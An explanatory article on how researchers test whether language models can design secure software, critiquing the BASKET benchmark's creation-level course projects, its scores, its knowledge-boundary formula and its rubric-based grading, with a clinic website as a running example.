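# Whether language models can design secure software, and how this is tested

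## What a secure design is and what the creation level asks for

Secure software design means deciding what a system has to protect, against whom, and how. *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), a guide from the IEEE Computer Society's Center for Secure Design, describes the goal as a system that enforces its rules on identity, permission and secrecy "even when the system is under attack". Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write software from briefs of a sentence or two, so they make many of these decisions. Researchers test how well models do this with creation tasks, which give a brief and ask for a new design or working system, with no list of answers to choose from. Much security testing instead uses recognition tasks, in which the model sees existing code or a design and has to tell whether,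 where or how it is insecure.

### One sentence from a clinic

Suppose a small clinic wants a website where patients log in and read their own medical records. A competent developer could build a working version in an afternoon. But the clinic's request leaves out almost everything that would make the site safe, so whoever builds it has to make those decisions, deliberately or by default.

If the site stores passwords as plain text, anyone who gets hold of the database, such as a thief, a curious employee or someone who finds an old backup, can log in as any patient. The usual remedy is to store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a one-way calculation, and to make that calculation slow so that guessing many passwords takes a long time. Arce and colleagues advise developers to reuse a password system that others have already tested.

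A secure design also has to protect the session. After login, the server sends the browser a token so that the patient doesn't have to retype the password on every page. If the site derives that token from something easy to find out, such as the user name, an attacker can forge it. If the token never expires, a patient who reads a test result on a library computer and leaves without logging out exposes the record to the next person who uses it. Logging people out after a few idle minutes helps, but Arce and colleagues warn that people who are constantly asked for a password learn to type it at any prompt, which makes them easy targets for phishing.

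The words "their own" partly specify who may read which record, but the patient's doctor presumably needs access too. The designer also has to decide whether to give access to the receptionist, the parent of a ten-year-old, the parent of a seventeen-year-old, or a nurse who left last month. If the clinic encrypts the records, the designer has to decide where to store the key. Any visitor can extract a key from code sent to the browser, and a thief who copies the whole server gets both the database and any key stored beside it.

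Authentication and authorization sound alike and are often confused. Authentication means establishing who a user or program is. Authorization, or access control, means deciding and enforcing what an identified user may read or do. Arce and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cash machine, where the card and PIN establish who the customer is, but the bank still has to decide how much that customer may withdraw today. On the clinic's site, even a flawless login page handles only authentication.

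A threat model describes what needs protecting, from whom, and what the attackers can do. In a short one for the clinic, the things to protect might be the privacy and accuracy of the records. The possible attackers might be strangers on the internet, former staff and other patients, all assumed to be able to alter whatever their own browser sends. The other patients are easy to forget because they are legitimate users with working passwords. A developer who worries only about strangers will put the effort into the login page and may see no reason to check anything after login.

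### Flaws in the plan and bugs in the code

A patient might open her medical record on a website and notice that the page's address ends in 1041. If she changes the number to 1042 and the site displays that record, she is reading a stranger's file, even though every line of the code may be working as its author intended.

MITRE's *CWE-639* describes the same trick with invoices. MITRE is a US non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue of types of software weakness. In the entry's example, a page shows customers a list of their own invoices and looks up the one they pick in the database by its number. The lookup uses a parameterised query, which passes the number to the database strictly as data. This stops an attacker from inserting commands, an attack called SQL injection (number 89 in the catalogue). SQL injection is a standard example of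 an implementation bug, meaning a weakness in how someone coded a sound plan. The page avoids that bug but will still show any invoice to any customer, because it never checks that the invoice belongs to the person asking for it.

The missing comparison is a design flaw, a security weakness in what the system was planned to do. The 2021 entry *Insecure Design* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, states, "An insecure design cannot be fixed by a perfect implementation." The code already carries out the plan, but the plan lacks the necessary control. A programmer could rewrite the page in a safer language, test every function and tidy every query, and users could still read other people's invoices.

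Design also affects how much damage a bug can do. Moses and Petullo (2014), in *Teaching Computer Security*, discuss Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. They blame some of the harm on design, because only one small, isolated process should have had access to the secret keys, and many applications had no such separation. The clinic faces the same choice when it decides where to keep its keys. Moses and Petullo also argue, largely from examples, that design flaws contribute more to the security problem than implementation defects do.

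The line between design flaws and implementation bugs is less clear than the definitions suggest. If the clinic's developer had written "patients see only their own records" in the plan but forgotten the check on one page, the definitions above would make that an implementation bug. Yet the page's code could be identical to code written from a plan with no ownership rule. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry for missing authorization, attributes the weakness to an omission during architecture and design, but also lists implementation as a stage at which it can arise. A language model that goes straight from brief to code may leave no written plan to consult. The practical convention is to class a missing ownership check as a design flaw, since the control is absent rather than badly made.

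Missing controls are also hard for automated tools to find. Some pages, such as the clinic's opening hours, need no check, and a scanner has trouble telling whether a check was left out deliberately or forgotten. For missing authorization, MITRE rates static analysis, the inspection of code without running it, as having limited effectiveness and design review as highly effective. In its entry on altered record numbers, MITRE gives static analysis a high rating but says only that such tools find some instances. The two ratings for static analysis seem inconsistent, and the more cautious one fits the clinic's case better because the clinic, not the programming language, determines who may see a record.

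Design flaws have had their own category in the OWASP Top 10, a periodic ranking of the main security risks in web applications, since 2021. In the latest edition, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), Insecure Design fell from fourth to sixth because two other categories overtook it, though OWASP also reports better threat modelling across the industry. The rank is a poor guide to how common design flaws are. OWASP says some overlap between categories is unavoidable, and the altered record number belongs to a different category, Broken Access Control, which ranks first. OWASP also says its data mostly cover what the industry can test automatically, so it fills two of the ten places from a survey of practitioners.

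### Bloom's six levels

The term "creation level" comes from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals in education. Benjamin Bloom and a group of examiners began work on it in 1949 so that universities could share exam questions. They published it in 1956, and a revised version followed in 2001. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) describes the six levels of the revised version, which are named with verbs instead of nouns. The revision also moved creating to the top, above evaluating.

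| Level | What the learner does, following Krathwohl | A task about the clinic's site |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieves knowledge from long-term memory | Pick the correct definition of SQL injection from four options |
| Understand | Works out the meaning of material | Explain why a login page does not keep patients out of each other's records |
| Apply | Carries out a procedure in a given situation | Store the passwords with a hashing library that the assignment names |
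| Analyze | Breaks material into parts and finds how they relate | Trace how a changed number in the address exposes another patient's record |
| Evaluate | Judges by criteria and standards | Decide whether an eight-hour session is acceptable on shared computers |
| Create | Puts elements together into a new and coherent whole | Design the site from the clinic's one sentence |

The difference between Apply and Create matters most here. Moses and Petullo give sample goals for access control at every level. At Apply, the student writes a program that constrains its users through access controls, so the teacher has already decided that the program needs them. At Create, the student designs a set of operations, objects and controls that achieve complete mediation, which means that every access to every object has to pass a check. To do this, the student has to work out which accesses exist and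 make sure that each one is checked. Krathwohl divides Create into generating, planning and producing. For the clinic, that would mean thinking of ways to identify patients and protect their records, choosing a scheme whose parts fit together, and building it.

The taxonomy was made for human learners. Bloom's group wanted to classify what teachers expect students to learn, and ordered the levels by how complex each kind of thinking seemed. They assumed that a student had to master each level before the next. The revisers relaxed that assumption and let the levels overlap, so explaining something (Understand) can be harder than executing a routine procedure (Apply). The levels also overlap for security tasks. Moses and Petullo place designing a new attack-resistant network protocol under Evaluate, though most readers would probably expect to find it under Create.

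*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) applied the six levels to models, using projects from a university course for the top level, Create. The levels are a reasonable way to sort tasks, but they don't describe how a model arrives at its answer, and a model may not find them difficult in the same order as a student does. A model whose training data held thousands of login pages might reproduce one more or less from memory, and a grader would then record a success at Create for something closer to Remember.

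### Three products that share a name

People use "secure design" to mean at least three things a model might produce, and a good result on one is weak evidence that the model would do well on the others.

One is a written design or threat model. For the clinic, this would be a few pages on what needs protecting, who might attack it, who may read which records, how long a session lasts and where the keys are stored. A reader can follow the reasoning and spot what is missing, but the document may contain an excellent ownership rule that no code enforces.

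When the clinic instead gets a working site built from a brief, the design decisions are hidden inside it, including defaults of the programming framework that nobody consciously chose. The ownership rule has to hold on every page that handles a record, including the print view and the download link that somebody added late.

When a model completes a function inside given code, most of the design has already been decided. For example, the model may receive the site's code with a gap where the function that fetches a record should go. If that function receives both the record number and the logged-in patient's identity, the model has what it needs to check that the record belongs to the patient, and a fairly strong hint to do so. If the function receives only the record number, the model may be unable to check ownership there, and whoever wrote the surrounding code is largely responsible.

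The common tests mostly assess either completed functions or knowledge and recognition. Siddiq and colleagues' review of earlier work lists large question banks, such as CyberMetric with its 10,000 items, and tests of short pieces of code. Among the code tests, SALLM has 100 Python prompts covering 45 CWE types, and SecurityEval also bases its prompts on CWE entries. Such a prompt starts from a known type of weakness, so the test's author has already noticed the danger. High scores are therefore decent evidence that a model avoids certain implementation bugs, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with the clinic's sentence. Even the collection that Siddiq and colleagues assembled to cover all six levels has only 12 creation tasks among its 1,172 items.

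Researchers score open-ended work by rubric, by attack or by expert audit. With a rubric, a human or model grader compares the work with a written list of criteria and awards points or levels for each. With an attack, a program runs exploit tests against the finished system, for instance by logging in as one patient and requesting another's record, and the system fails if the attack succeeds. In an expert audit, a security specialist examines the design, the code or both, and reports any weaknesses, including ones nobody listed in advance. Attacks need running code, so they suit the working system and the completed function, if the function has enough code around it to run. A written design can't be run, so its grade depends on the judgement of whoever reads it.

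## The course projects that test the creation level

In December 2025, Siddiq and colleagues published a study whose test collection is called BASKET. They concluded that language models recall security facts and identify known weaknesses well, but do significantly worse when they have to assess an architecture or create a secure system. None of the earlier benchmarks they reviewed tested creative secure design in a controlled way, so the evidence for the claim about creation comes from BASKET's 12 creation tasks. The scores on those tasks support the claim for two of the five models, both small. The other three show little decline, apart from one very bad answer by Google's Gemini.

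### Where the tasks come from

| Level | Task | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Multiple-choice questions | 266 | Share of correct answers |
| Understand, Apply, Analyze | Quiz questions from an introductory security course | 68 | 1 to 5 |
| Understand, Apply, Analyze | Questions about insecure Python code | 800 | 1 to 5 |
| Evaluate | Threat models of existing web applications | 26 | Out of 100 |
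| Create | Parts of five graduate course projects | 12 | Each project out of 10 |

For the lowest level, Siddiq and colleagues took 142 questions from online courses by Codio, IBM and Google and another 124 from quiz websites. They reworded all of them because the originals might be in a model's training data. They acknowledge that some scores may still be too high because similar questions circulate widely.

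The Python code in the middle levels comes from SALLM. Siddiq and colleagues asked eight questions about each of its 100 insecure programs, covering what the weakness was, how an attacker could exploit it and how to fix it. In some questions, they told the model in advance that the code was insecure. The boundaries between these levels are loose. Siddiq and colleagues count repairing code as Apply in their overview, but they scored it under Analyze in the experiments.

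At the Evaluate level, each language model wrote threat models for 26 web applications that XBOW, a security start-up, had released with known weaknesses. Two of the researchers graded the reports, partly on presentation. GPT-4o-Mini earned about 2 of the 10 points for a good overview but 28 of the 30 for identifying and documenting threats.

The five models were GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-5-Mini from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google, Llama-3.1 from Meta and Qwen-2.5 from Alibaba. The Llama and Qwen versions have about 8 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and are small enough to run on a good desktop computer. Siddiq and colleagues describe the selection as representative of the state of the art at the time. That description is generous, since OpenAI and Google both sold larger and stronger models than the ones tested. All five are small and, by late 2026, old,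 so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

### Five assignments from one course

The creation tasks come from a graduate course in secure software engineering that Joanna Santos, the study's senior author, teaches at the University of Notre Dame. Siddiq and colleagues describe each project in one line and put the details and grading rubrics in an online replication package. The first project is to come up with ways to collect and analyse data about a system's security. The second covers weaknesses in web applications, the third covers threat modelling and the security of Python web applications, and the fourth covers static analysis. The fifth combines secure coding with dynamic testing, in which a tool probes a running program.

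Little of this work resembles the clinic's one-sentence request for a website. Threat modelling is design work, and the web and secure-coding projects may involve some design too, but none of the five descriptions mentions building a whole system from a brief. The prompt had a slot for "initial code", so in at least some projects the model probably started from a program for which somebody else had made the first decisions. The case studies one level down arguably require more design thinking than the static analysis project, because the model has to work out what a whole application should protect and from whom.

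Siddiq and colleagues justify the label "Create" by noting that students had to write completely new code, make design trade-offs and produce something original. The label fits the definition of the level, because a new script that counts the known weaknesses in a program is a coherent whole, just as a website is. But the script examines someone else's system, and a model could write an excellent one and still build a clinic site that lets patients read each other's records.

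The course syllabus gives another reason to doubt that the projects test the creation level. Santos's syllabus for autumn 2025, *CSE-60770 Secure Software Engineering*, lists five homeworks whose dates fit the order of the five projects. The second homework came out during the lectures on the OWASP Top 10, the third just after those on threat modelling, and the fifth during those on secure coding. The homeworks and the projects are probably the same assignments. If so, Santos meant them to let students "apply the studied concepts", which sounds more like Bloom's third level, applying, than the sixth, creating. The coursework that looks most like creation is a semester-long research project on a topic that each student negotiates with the teacher. It counts for 30% of the grade, and the five homeworks together count for 20%.

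The course has also changed. In 2022, according to Santos's *CSE-60770 (40770) Secure Software Engineering*, it had lectures on secure design and design flaws, security requirements, and security patterns. The 2025 lecture titles include none of these topics, though threat modelling remains, and static analysis runs across five lectures. The homeworks probably reflect that emphasis. Siddiq and colleagues similarly say that the projects reflect one instructor's framing of the subject, and they treat them as targeted stress tests that may not represent security engineering in general.

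### One answer and one grader

Each model received an instruction to act as an expert in software security and give "clear, accurate, and concise answers", followed by the project. Four of the models answered once at a temperature of 0.2 and once at 0.8. This setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, so a higher value makes answers more varied. GPT-5-Mini answered once, at 1.0, because OpenAI did not allow any other value. In total, there were nine sets of answers, with 108 graded parts.

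The researchers capped answers at 4,096 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), or roughly 3,000 English words, for every model except GPT-5-Mini. The limit is tighter if an answer has to include both a program and an explanation of it. If the homeworks are the projects, students in 2025 had 13 to 29 days for each one. They could also run their code, read the error message and try again.

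The score depends partly on these conditions. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, criticises evaluations that reduce them all to one number. It proposes describing an evaluation by the task, the available context, the model, its tools and permissions, the checks on its output, its budget for retries and the human help it receives. BASKET's creation runs had a task, some context and a model, but very little of the rest. A developer today would more likely give the clinic's request to a coding agent, which is a language model that plans, edits files, runs programs and revises its work over many steps. BASKET provides no direct evidence about how well an agent would do, even one built on one of the same five models.

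The first author, who had taken the course, graded every project out of 10 using rubrics written in advance. Santos, who had taught it, resolved any discrepancies. Both knew the assignments well, which helps. But only one person graded the projects, so agreement between graders can't be measured. Siddiq and colleagues report agreement figures for the lower levels, where agreement was only moderate.

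### The project scores

The table shows the published total for each project. The last column is the plain average of the five totals.

| Model and temperature | Metrics | Web weaknesses | Threat modelling and Python web security | Static analysis | Secure coding and dynamic testing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 0.2 | 9.25 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8.85 |
| GPT-5-Mini, 1.0 | 8 | 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 9 | 8.70 |
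| GPT-4o-Mini, 0.8 | 8.25 | 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 8 | 8.55 |
| GPT-4o-Mini, 0.2 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 7.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 0.8 | 9.25 | 10 | 6.5 | 1 | 9 | 7.15 |
| Llama-3.1, 0.8 | 7.25 | 5 | 3.5 | 10 | 5 | 6.15 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.8 | 7 | 10 | 6.5 | 1 | 6 | 6.10 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.2 | 5.75 | 10 | 6.5 | 1 | 5 | 5.65 |
| Llama-3.1, 0.2 | 5 | 7 | 8.5 | 1 | 6 | 5.50 |

Siddiq and colleagues write that on these projects "all models faltered in most of the cases". This seems inconsistent with the totals, since GPT-5-Mini's marks were good, and across all models 24 of the 45 totals are 8 or higher and 11 are perfect.

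The static analysis project accounts for much of the shortfall in the lower half of the table. Every answer to it scored either 10 or 1. Llama scored 1 at the low temperature and 10 at the high one, while Gemini did the reverse. That nine-point difference changes a five-project average by 1.8 points. Without this project, Qwen at the high temperature would average about 7.4 and move ahead of GPT-4o-Mini at the low temperature, which would average 7.25.

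With only one answer per setting, such swings could be due to either temperature or chance. GPT-4o-Mini's total on the metrics project rose from 3 to 8.25 at the higher temperature, almost entirely because its mark on one part went from 2 to 7. Several answers at each setting would have shown whether this happens regularly. For the multiple-choice questions, Siddiq and colleagues collected eight answers per setting from every model except GPT-5-Mini.

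Some totals also don't match the sum of their parts. Gemini at the high temperature has marks of 0 and 6 on the two parts of the static analysis project, but a total of 1. The 6 is probably a misprint for 1, because no other answer earned more than 5 on that part, and two parts worth 5 each would make the full 10. If the 6 is right, Gemini's mean rises from 7.15 to 8.15. On the threat-modelling project, Gemini and GPT-4o-Mini, both at the high temperature, each have marks of 5.5 and 1.5 but a total of 6.5 instead of 7. Correcting that would raise each mean by only 0.1 points.

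The threat-modelling project provides the strongest evidence for the study's pessimistic conclusion about design. It is the closest of the five projects to design work, and GPT-5-Mini got its lowest mark on it, 6.5. But Llama at the low temperature, which came last overall, got the highest mark on this project, and GPT-5-Mini averaged nearly 93 out of 100 on the threat models at the level below. These results are too erratic to support much of a conclusion from one project.

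### The knowledge boundary

Siddiq and colleagues also reduce each model's results to what they call a software security knowledge boundary, meaning the highest of Bloom's levels up to which the model performs reliably. They first convert the raw score R of model m at level l to a number S between 0 and 1:

$$S(m, l) = \frac{R(m, l) - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores that the grading allows. They then choose a threshold, τ, and define the boundary as

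$$K_B(m) = \max\{\, l_k : S(m, l_j) \geq \tau \ \text{for every } j \leq k \,\}$$

To have its boundary at a given level, a model has to reach the threshold at that level and at every level below it. A model that falls short at the first level has no boundary, however well it does at the others.

At the high temperature, GPT-4o-Mini answered 70% of the website questions and 89% of the online-course questions correctly on a first try. Siddiq and colleagues combine the two with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower score. The result is 2 × 0.70 × 0.89 / (0.70 + 0.89), or 0.784. With a threshold of 0.8, the model fails at the Remember level, so its boundary is "None" and its average of 8.55 on the creation projects, third best of the nine, doesn't count.

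At the low temperature, the same model answered 73% of the website questions correctly. This raised its combined score to 0.802 and its boundary from None to Evaluate, even though its project average was lower, at 7.8. Siddiq and colleagues say the drop to None at the high temperature illustrates how randomness can undermine reliability. But the model's website results at the two temperatures differ by three percentage points, or about four of the 124 questions.

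The next table compares the first level with the top two, each as a fraction of the maximum, with the published boundary at the 0.8 threshold.

| Model and temperature | Remember | Evaluate | Create | Boundary at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini, 1.0 | 0.860 | 0.928 | 0.870 | Create |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 0.2 | 0.854 | 0.686 | 0.885 | Analyze |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, 0.8 | 0.864 | 0.874 | 0.715 | Evaluate |
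| GPT-4o-Mini, 0.2 | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.780 | Evaluate |
| GPT-4o-Mini, 0.8 | 0.784 | 0.813 | 0.855 | None |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.670 | 0.565 | Analyze |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.685 | 0.610 | Analyze |
| Llama-3.1, 0.2 | 0.755 | 0.486 | 0.550 | None |
| Llama-3.1, 0.8 | 0.729 | 0.469 | 0.615 | None |

The study's claim of a decline depends on comparing the share of multiple-choice questions a model answered correctly with its mark for homework, and the two are only roughly comparable. Llama and Qwen do score clearly lower at the last level, Create, than at the first, Remember. GPT-5-Mini doesn't, and in three of the nine rows the Create score is higher than the Remember score. It would be safer to conclude that small open models from 2024 struggled with these projects than that models in general decline at the creation level.

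The boundaries don't show this. Gemini at the low temperature has the best creation score, but its boundary is Analyze because it did poorly on the case studies. At the high temperature, its boundary of Evaluate depends on the suspect total for static analysis. If the 1 were a 6, its creation score would pass 0.8 and its boundary would move up to Create. Qwen is also borderline. Its score at Remember, calculated from the rounded figures, is 0.7999 at both temperatures, so the unrounded figures must have been slightly higher for it to have a boundary at all.

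The conversion of scores also has a problem. Siddiq and colleagues write that thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 correspond to raw scores of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 on the scale from 1 to 5. But their formula, (raw score − 1) / (5 − 1), converts those raw scores to 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. The stated thresholds match only if one divides the raw scores by five.

The published boundaries suggest that the raw scores were divided by five. At Analyze, Gemini at the low temperature scored 4.21 on the quiz questions and between 4.00 and 4.13 on the Python ones. Under the printed formula, a threshold of 0.8 requires a raw score of 4.2, so Gemini's Python scores would have failed and its boundary would have been Apply. Dividing by five also inflates scores at the middle levels. Their rubrics start at 1, so a worthless answer gets 0.2, whereas a worthless project can get 0. A model that did equally well on both would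 therefore appear to decline slightly at the creation level.

The formula also treats Bloom's levels as a "cumulative hierarchy", Krathwohl's term for an assumption that the taxonomy's revisers relaxed. *EduEval* (2025), a benchmark for language models in Chinese education, criticises this rigid progression and uses six levels of its own that don't imply a linear order of abilities. Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge similar criticism, but say they use the taxonomy only as a scaffold for designing tasks, without assuming anything about how models reason. This reasonably defends the six categories, but it doesn't justify the boundary, which makes sense only if success at a high level means little without success at lower ones. Their own results are evidence against that, because GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini each failed a lower level and still did well on the projects.

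### The 51 misconceptions

Siddiq and colleagues also collected the answers that scored 60% or less, labelled the errors in them and grouped the labels into 51 recurring misconceptions across the six levels. The problems with the scores affect this part of the study less, since a wrong statement about security is wrong whatever mark it received.

At the lower levels, many errors were muddled definitions. Models confused authentication with authorization and described MD5, an old hash function, as encryption. They also invented an attack called "Distributed XSS". The real attack, cross-site scripting (XSS), plants a script in a web page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers. When they had to apply what they knew, models treated predictable random numbers as secure and assumed that temporary files were safe by default. At the Evaluate level, some answers presented HTTPS as a defence against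 cross-site scripting, but HTTPS only encrypts traffic between browser and server, so the malicious script would still reach the browser.

Siddiq and colleagues list six misconceptions at the creation level. The right-hand column gives the usual objection to each.

| What the models proposed or claimed | The trouble with it |
|---|---|
| An object-relational mapping, a library that writes database queries for the programmer, is enough to stop SQL injection | Most such libraries also let programmers write raw queries |
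| Checking that a request uses POST, the method browsers use to submit forms, stops cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request | A hostile page can submit a form too |
| Requiring POST stops users from opening other people's records | The site still never checks who owns the record |
| Cracking MD5 by brute force is trivial | This holds for short or common passwords, but not for long random ones |
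| Static analysis is very good at finding command injection, in which an attacker slips commands to the operating system (CWE-78) | Such tools miss cases, and the models overestimated them |
| Simple text matching of product names can link a program's components to known vulnerabilities | The same product may appear under several names, and different products under similar ones |

In both errors about POST, the model treats the form of a request as if it proved something about the sender or what the sender may do. A clinic site built on that assumption would look protected in a quick review because its code would contain a check. The last two errors concern tools for examining software, as one would expect from projects that involve so much analysis.

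A few entries are debatable. Overestimating how easily MD5 can be broken is a fairly harmless mistake in a design, because someone who makes it will at least avoid using MD5 for passwords. At a lower level, Siddiq and colleagues treat it as an error to call division by zero a security vulnerability, but MITRE's catalogue includes division by zero because an attacker who can trigger it may be able to crash a service.

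Research on students has found many of the same errors, including confusing authentication with authorization and expecting too much from encryption and security tools. Siddiq and colleagues think that invented attacks and confident self-contradiction are much less common in people. They describe the list as a snapshot of the models they tested and warn against assuming that later models share these misconceptions.

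The method is also more likely to catch false statements than omissions. Researchers can label the claim that POST defends against forged requests as an error, but if a design for the clinic never mentions when a session should end, a grader would notice only by looking for that omission.

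## Grading open-ended designs by rubric, checklist and judge

A rubric's author chooses the criteria, assigns points to each and describes weak and strong work. Graders then pick a level for each criterion, add up the points and settle their disagreements. Every step takes judgement, so the same design for the clinic's website can score 90 or fail depending on the choices the author and graders make.

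### A rubric for threat models

Siddiq and colleagues graded the threat models at their Evaluate level with a 100-point rubric. Each rubric category has five levels, and the table summarizes the lowest and highest.

| Category | Points | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements | 5 | Not met, for example fewer than five threats | Met with exceptional quality |
| Overview | 10 | Disorganised and unclear | Clear, concise and professional |
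| Product assets | 15 | Incomplete or inaccurate | Comprehensive, including how assets change and become obsolete |
| Architecture overview | 20 | Vague, with key components missing | Detailed, including future changes |
| Application decomposition | 10 | Superficial, with no clear diagram | High-quality profile and data-flow diagram |
| Threat identification and documentation | 30 | Fewer than five threats, or irrelevant ones | At least five distinct threats, fully documented |
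| Threat rating | 10 | No DREAD rating, or an inconsistent one | Strong, systematic and well justified |

In the threats category, the report must sort threats by STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a new threat-modelling method, credits the list to Kohnfelder and Garg at Microsoft. On the clinic's site, spoofing is logging in as someone else, and tampering is altering a test result. Repudiation is denying an action that the site never logged. Information disclosure includes reading a stranger's record by changing 1041 to 1042. Denial of service is taking the site offline, and elevation of privilege is gaining a doctor's permissions from a patient's account. *TRACE* criticises the six categories for leaving out who is acting and whether the action was authorised, so a designer could fill in all six without considering other patients as possible attackers.

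STRIDE doesn't rank threats, so the last category uses DREAD, which rates each threat by how much damage it does, how reliably an attacker can reproduce it, how easy it is to exploit, how many users it affects and how easy it is to discover. According to *TRACE*, DREAD was deprecated because it is subjective. The rubric's levels are also somewhat subjective. Level 4 for threat rating is a "systematic, logical, well-justified risk assessment", and level 5 adds only the word "strong". Two graders are much more likely to agree on whether a report has five threats than on which of these levels it meets.

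If graders choose level ℓ (from 1 to 5) in a category worth w points, the natural way to calculate the total is

$$\text{total} = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{\ell_i}{5}$$

The published averages fit this formula. For example, GPT-4o-Mini averaged 2.08 out of 10 for the overview at the low temperature, and 25 reports at level 1 and one at level 2 would give that average.

Suppose a threat model of the clinic's site is excellent except that it contains only three threats. It would drop to level 1 in two categories, minimum requirements and threat identification, but still earn 72 points, more than Qwen's averages of 67 and 68. The rubric also has no category for finding the weaknesses that XBOW planted in the applications. The graders had a list of them, but a report with five other relevant, well-documented threats could get full marks under the written criteria.

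Using other criteria would change which reports score well. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful description identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. A report could include every field in the rubric's documentation list and still offer generic advice.

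### How far two graders agree

Suppose two graders each mark 200 designs for the clinic as acceptable or unacceptable. The first accepts 120 (60%) and the second accepts 90 (45%). They agree on 140, so their observed agreement is 0.70.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. If both gave out verdicts at random, at the same rates as before, they would both accept 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 of the designs and both reject 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. Their chance agreement is therefore 0.49. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders covered:

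$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.41$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Siddiq and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.41 on a sample of 237 answers to quiz questions and 0.42 on 365 answers about insecure Python code. There is no kappa for the creation projects. A quiz question has a narrower range of good answers than a project does, so agreement on the projects could easily have been lower.

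Plain kappa also treats every disagreement alike, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises disagreements by the square of the distance, which would make the second count 16 times as much. Siddiq and colleagues name only Cohen's kappa and don't mention weighting, and some of their disagreement may have been over neighbouring levels.

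The senior author settled the differences, and the graders then divided the answers among themselves, so most answers at these levels got their final mark from one grader applying the agreed criteria. Discussion presumably made the graders more consistent, but measuring the improvement would have required a second round of double grading.

### Nine criteria out of ten

A rubric's total score can be misleading even when graders agree perfectly. Suppose a rubric for the clinic has ten equally weighted criteria, including slow password hashing, session limits, encrypted backups and access control. A design that meets every criterion except access control scores 90%, even though any patient who logs in can read every record.

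A second design has sound access control but misses three less important criteria, such as a warning about logins from new devices. It scores 70%, so a clinic that chose by total score would pick the first design, which is worse.

Severity weighting gives more points to criteria whose failure does more harm. If access control counts w times as much as each of the other criteria, the first design scores 9/(9 + w) and the second scores (6 + w)/(9 + w), so the second scores higher when w is greater than 3. But with a weight of 4, the first design still gets 69%, which many courses would count as a pass.

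If access control is a pass-or-fail requirement, a design without it fails regardless of what else it contains. Siddiq and colleagues used pass-or-fail grading at their lowest level, where a model had to select every correct option and no others on the 32 multiple-choice questions with several right answers. They added up points at the upper levels, where an omission could expose a whole database.

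Gates also have drawbacks. A design that fails for one forgotten page gets the same result as one with no security at all, which makes progress hard to see. Small risks of failure also add up across gates. If a designer has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent gates, the chance of passing them all is only about 60%. And a single grading mistake at a gate can change the whole result. A reasonable compromise is to use gates for the few failures that, under the threat model, would defeat the system's purpose, and to award points for the rest.

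### Checklists and answer keys

A checklist is a rubric made of yes-or-no items, often drawn from a published standard. Graders who use the same checklist look for the same things, and a designer who disagrees with a mark can dispute a specific item. A checklist also helps graders notice omissions, because they have to write "no" beside each listed control that the design lacks.

*CIPHER* (2026), a test of cryptographic code, does more to make grading repeatable. Its judge, a language model, works from a fixed list of vulnerabilities and must cite the lines of code that support each finding. The test combines the results of several passes by the judge. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which covers the security of mobile networks, gives its judge one list of points that an answer must mention and another of points that it must not. With a list of forbidden points, a judge would catch the claim that requiring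 POST protects other people's records.

Checklists work less well when the flaw lies in how individually sound parts combine. Suppose the clinic's site lets patients change their email address and sends password-reset links only to the address on file. Each feature would pass on its own. But if the site doesn't ask for the password before changing the address, someone who finds an open session on a library computer can enter their own address, request a reset and take over the account. The session limit no longer contains the harm, because the attacker still has the account after the session ends. A checklist can include an item for this, but only after someone has thought about how the features interact.

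Some researchers grade threat models against an answer key instead. In *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) had pairs of security engineers write reference threat models for 100 cloud systems, then measured how much of each reference a model reproduced. Scores depended heavily on which labels they compared. GPT-4.1, given the infrastructure code, a coded diagram and three examples, scored 98.7% on STRIDE categories, 49.9% on MITRE ATT&CK (a catalogue of attackers' techniques) and 39.1% on CWE numbers. STRIDE has only six labels, so a long report will probably include most of them.

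Munshi and colleagues also measured how similar the wording was. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It calculates R, that sequence's share of the reference, and P, its share of the answer, and combines them with β = 1.2:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

If the reference is "the server checks who owns the record" and the answer is "the server never checks who owns the record", then recall is 1, precision is 7/8 and the score is above 0.9, even though the two designs are opposites.

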